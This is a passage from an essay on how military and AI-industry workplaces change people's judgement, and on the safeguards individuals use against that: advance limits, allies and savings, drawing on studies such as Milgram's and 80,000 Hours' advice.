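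She also doesn't think the Army crushes disagreement. In some ways she found it easier to disagree there, because everyone knows the polite way to do it is to use the person's title and raise the matter in private. Arguing in public wins no credit. She once got a special forces unit to tone down its anti-gay insults by inventing a rule that anyone who made one had to add "and so am I". She had no authority to make rules, but the soldiers followed this one because it was funny. Informal influence like this is real, but it's much easier to use to change how soldiers talk than to dissuade a general who wants a weapon.

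Research suggests that armed forces both attract certain people and change them. Joshua Jackson and colleagues (2012) followed more than 1,200 young German men who chose either military or civilian service. Those who chose the military were already less agreeable (less warm and cooperative). Military training seems to have lowered their agreeableness a little further, and the difference was still there five years later.

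Argentina offers a cleaner test because it used to choose conscripts by lottery. Ertola Navajas and colleagues (2022) compared men drafted through the lottery with men who were not, and found that the former conscripts were more likely to have a military outlook many years later. Since chance decided who served, military service probably caused the difference. However, these studies concern young conscripts, so they are weak evidence about a 35-year-old engineer who goes home every evening. They also did not measure whether people became more willing to accept civilian deaths.

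### What people do to protect their judgement

80,000 Hours gives the most detailed advice, written in 2023 for people joining AI companies. It warns that workplaces change people's views without giving them any argument they would have accepted before joining. It says people especially sensitive to social pressure should probably avoid such jobs. It suggests that everyone else consult others before accepting, stay close to people who share their concerns, keep asking whether they could leave, and try to save enough to live on for 6 to 12 months.

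80,000 Hours also recommends spending almost all working time on doing the job well, because criticism counts for more when it comes from a high performer. That is probably true, but following this advice is also how the effectiveness trap begins, so the advice needs a limit on how long to wait before speaking up.

People can set limits by writing down in advance what would make the job unacceptable. A tester might decide to object in writing if a manager changes a test result, and to resign if it happens twice. Such limits are more useful than a plan to refuse a terrible final order, like the one the Royal Navy officer imagined, because they cover things that are likely to happen. A commenter on *Remembering Joseph Rotblat born on this day in 1908* plans to hold regular ethical reviews of projects that raise doubts or take at least three months of full-time work. A reply suggests judging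 how much reflection a project needs by multiplying the seriousness of the doubts by the project's length.

There is some evidence that planning ahead helps. Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran (2006) combined 94 tests of "if this happens, I will do that" plans and found that people who made them were considerably more likely to achieve their goals. Most of the goals were things like exercising or finishing a task, so the results may not apply to resigning from a job. Rotblat effectively had such a plan, since he had joined only to stop Germany from getting the bomb first. Yet he says many of his colleagues joined mainly for the same reason and kept working after that reason no longer applied.

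The value of allies has better experimental support. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, an experimenter told participants to give another person what they believed were painful electric shocks. In the best-known version, 65% continued to the highest level. When two other people in the room refused to go on, only 10% went that far. The two who refused were actors and the participants did not know the experimenter, so a real office would be different. But the result suggests an objector needs at least one ally at work, and friends outside may not be enough.

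People in classified jobs can't tell outside friends the facts of their work. Friends can still ask every few months whether the person has crossed any of the limits that person wrote down before starting, and has begun to make excuses for it. The list of limits can't contain secrets, which is a good reason to write it before the first day.

Savings help only people who are free to leave, and officers often aren't. Pensions make leaving even harder for people who have served a long time. American military pensions normally start only after 20 years of service, when they pay at least 40% of average basic pay under the current system. For someone whose basic pay averaged $120,000, that is $48,000 a year for life, so an officer who resigns on principle in year 18 gives up far more than a recruit who resigns in year four.
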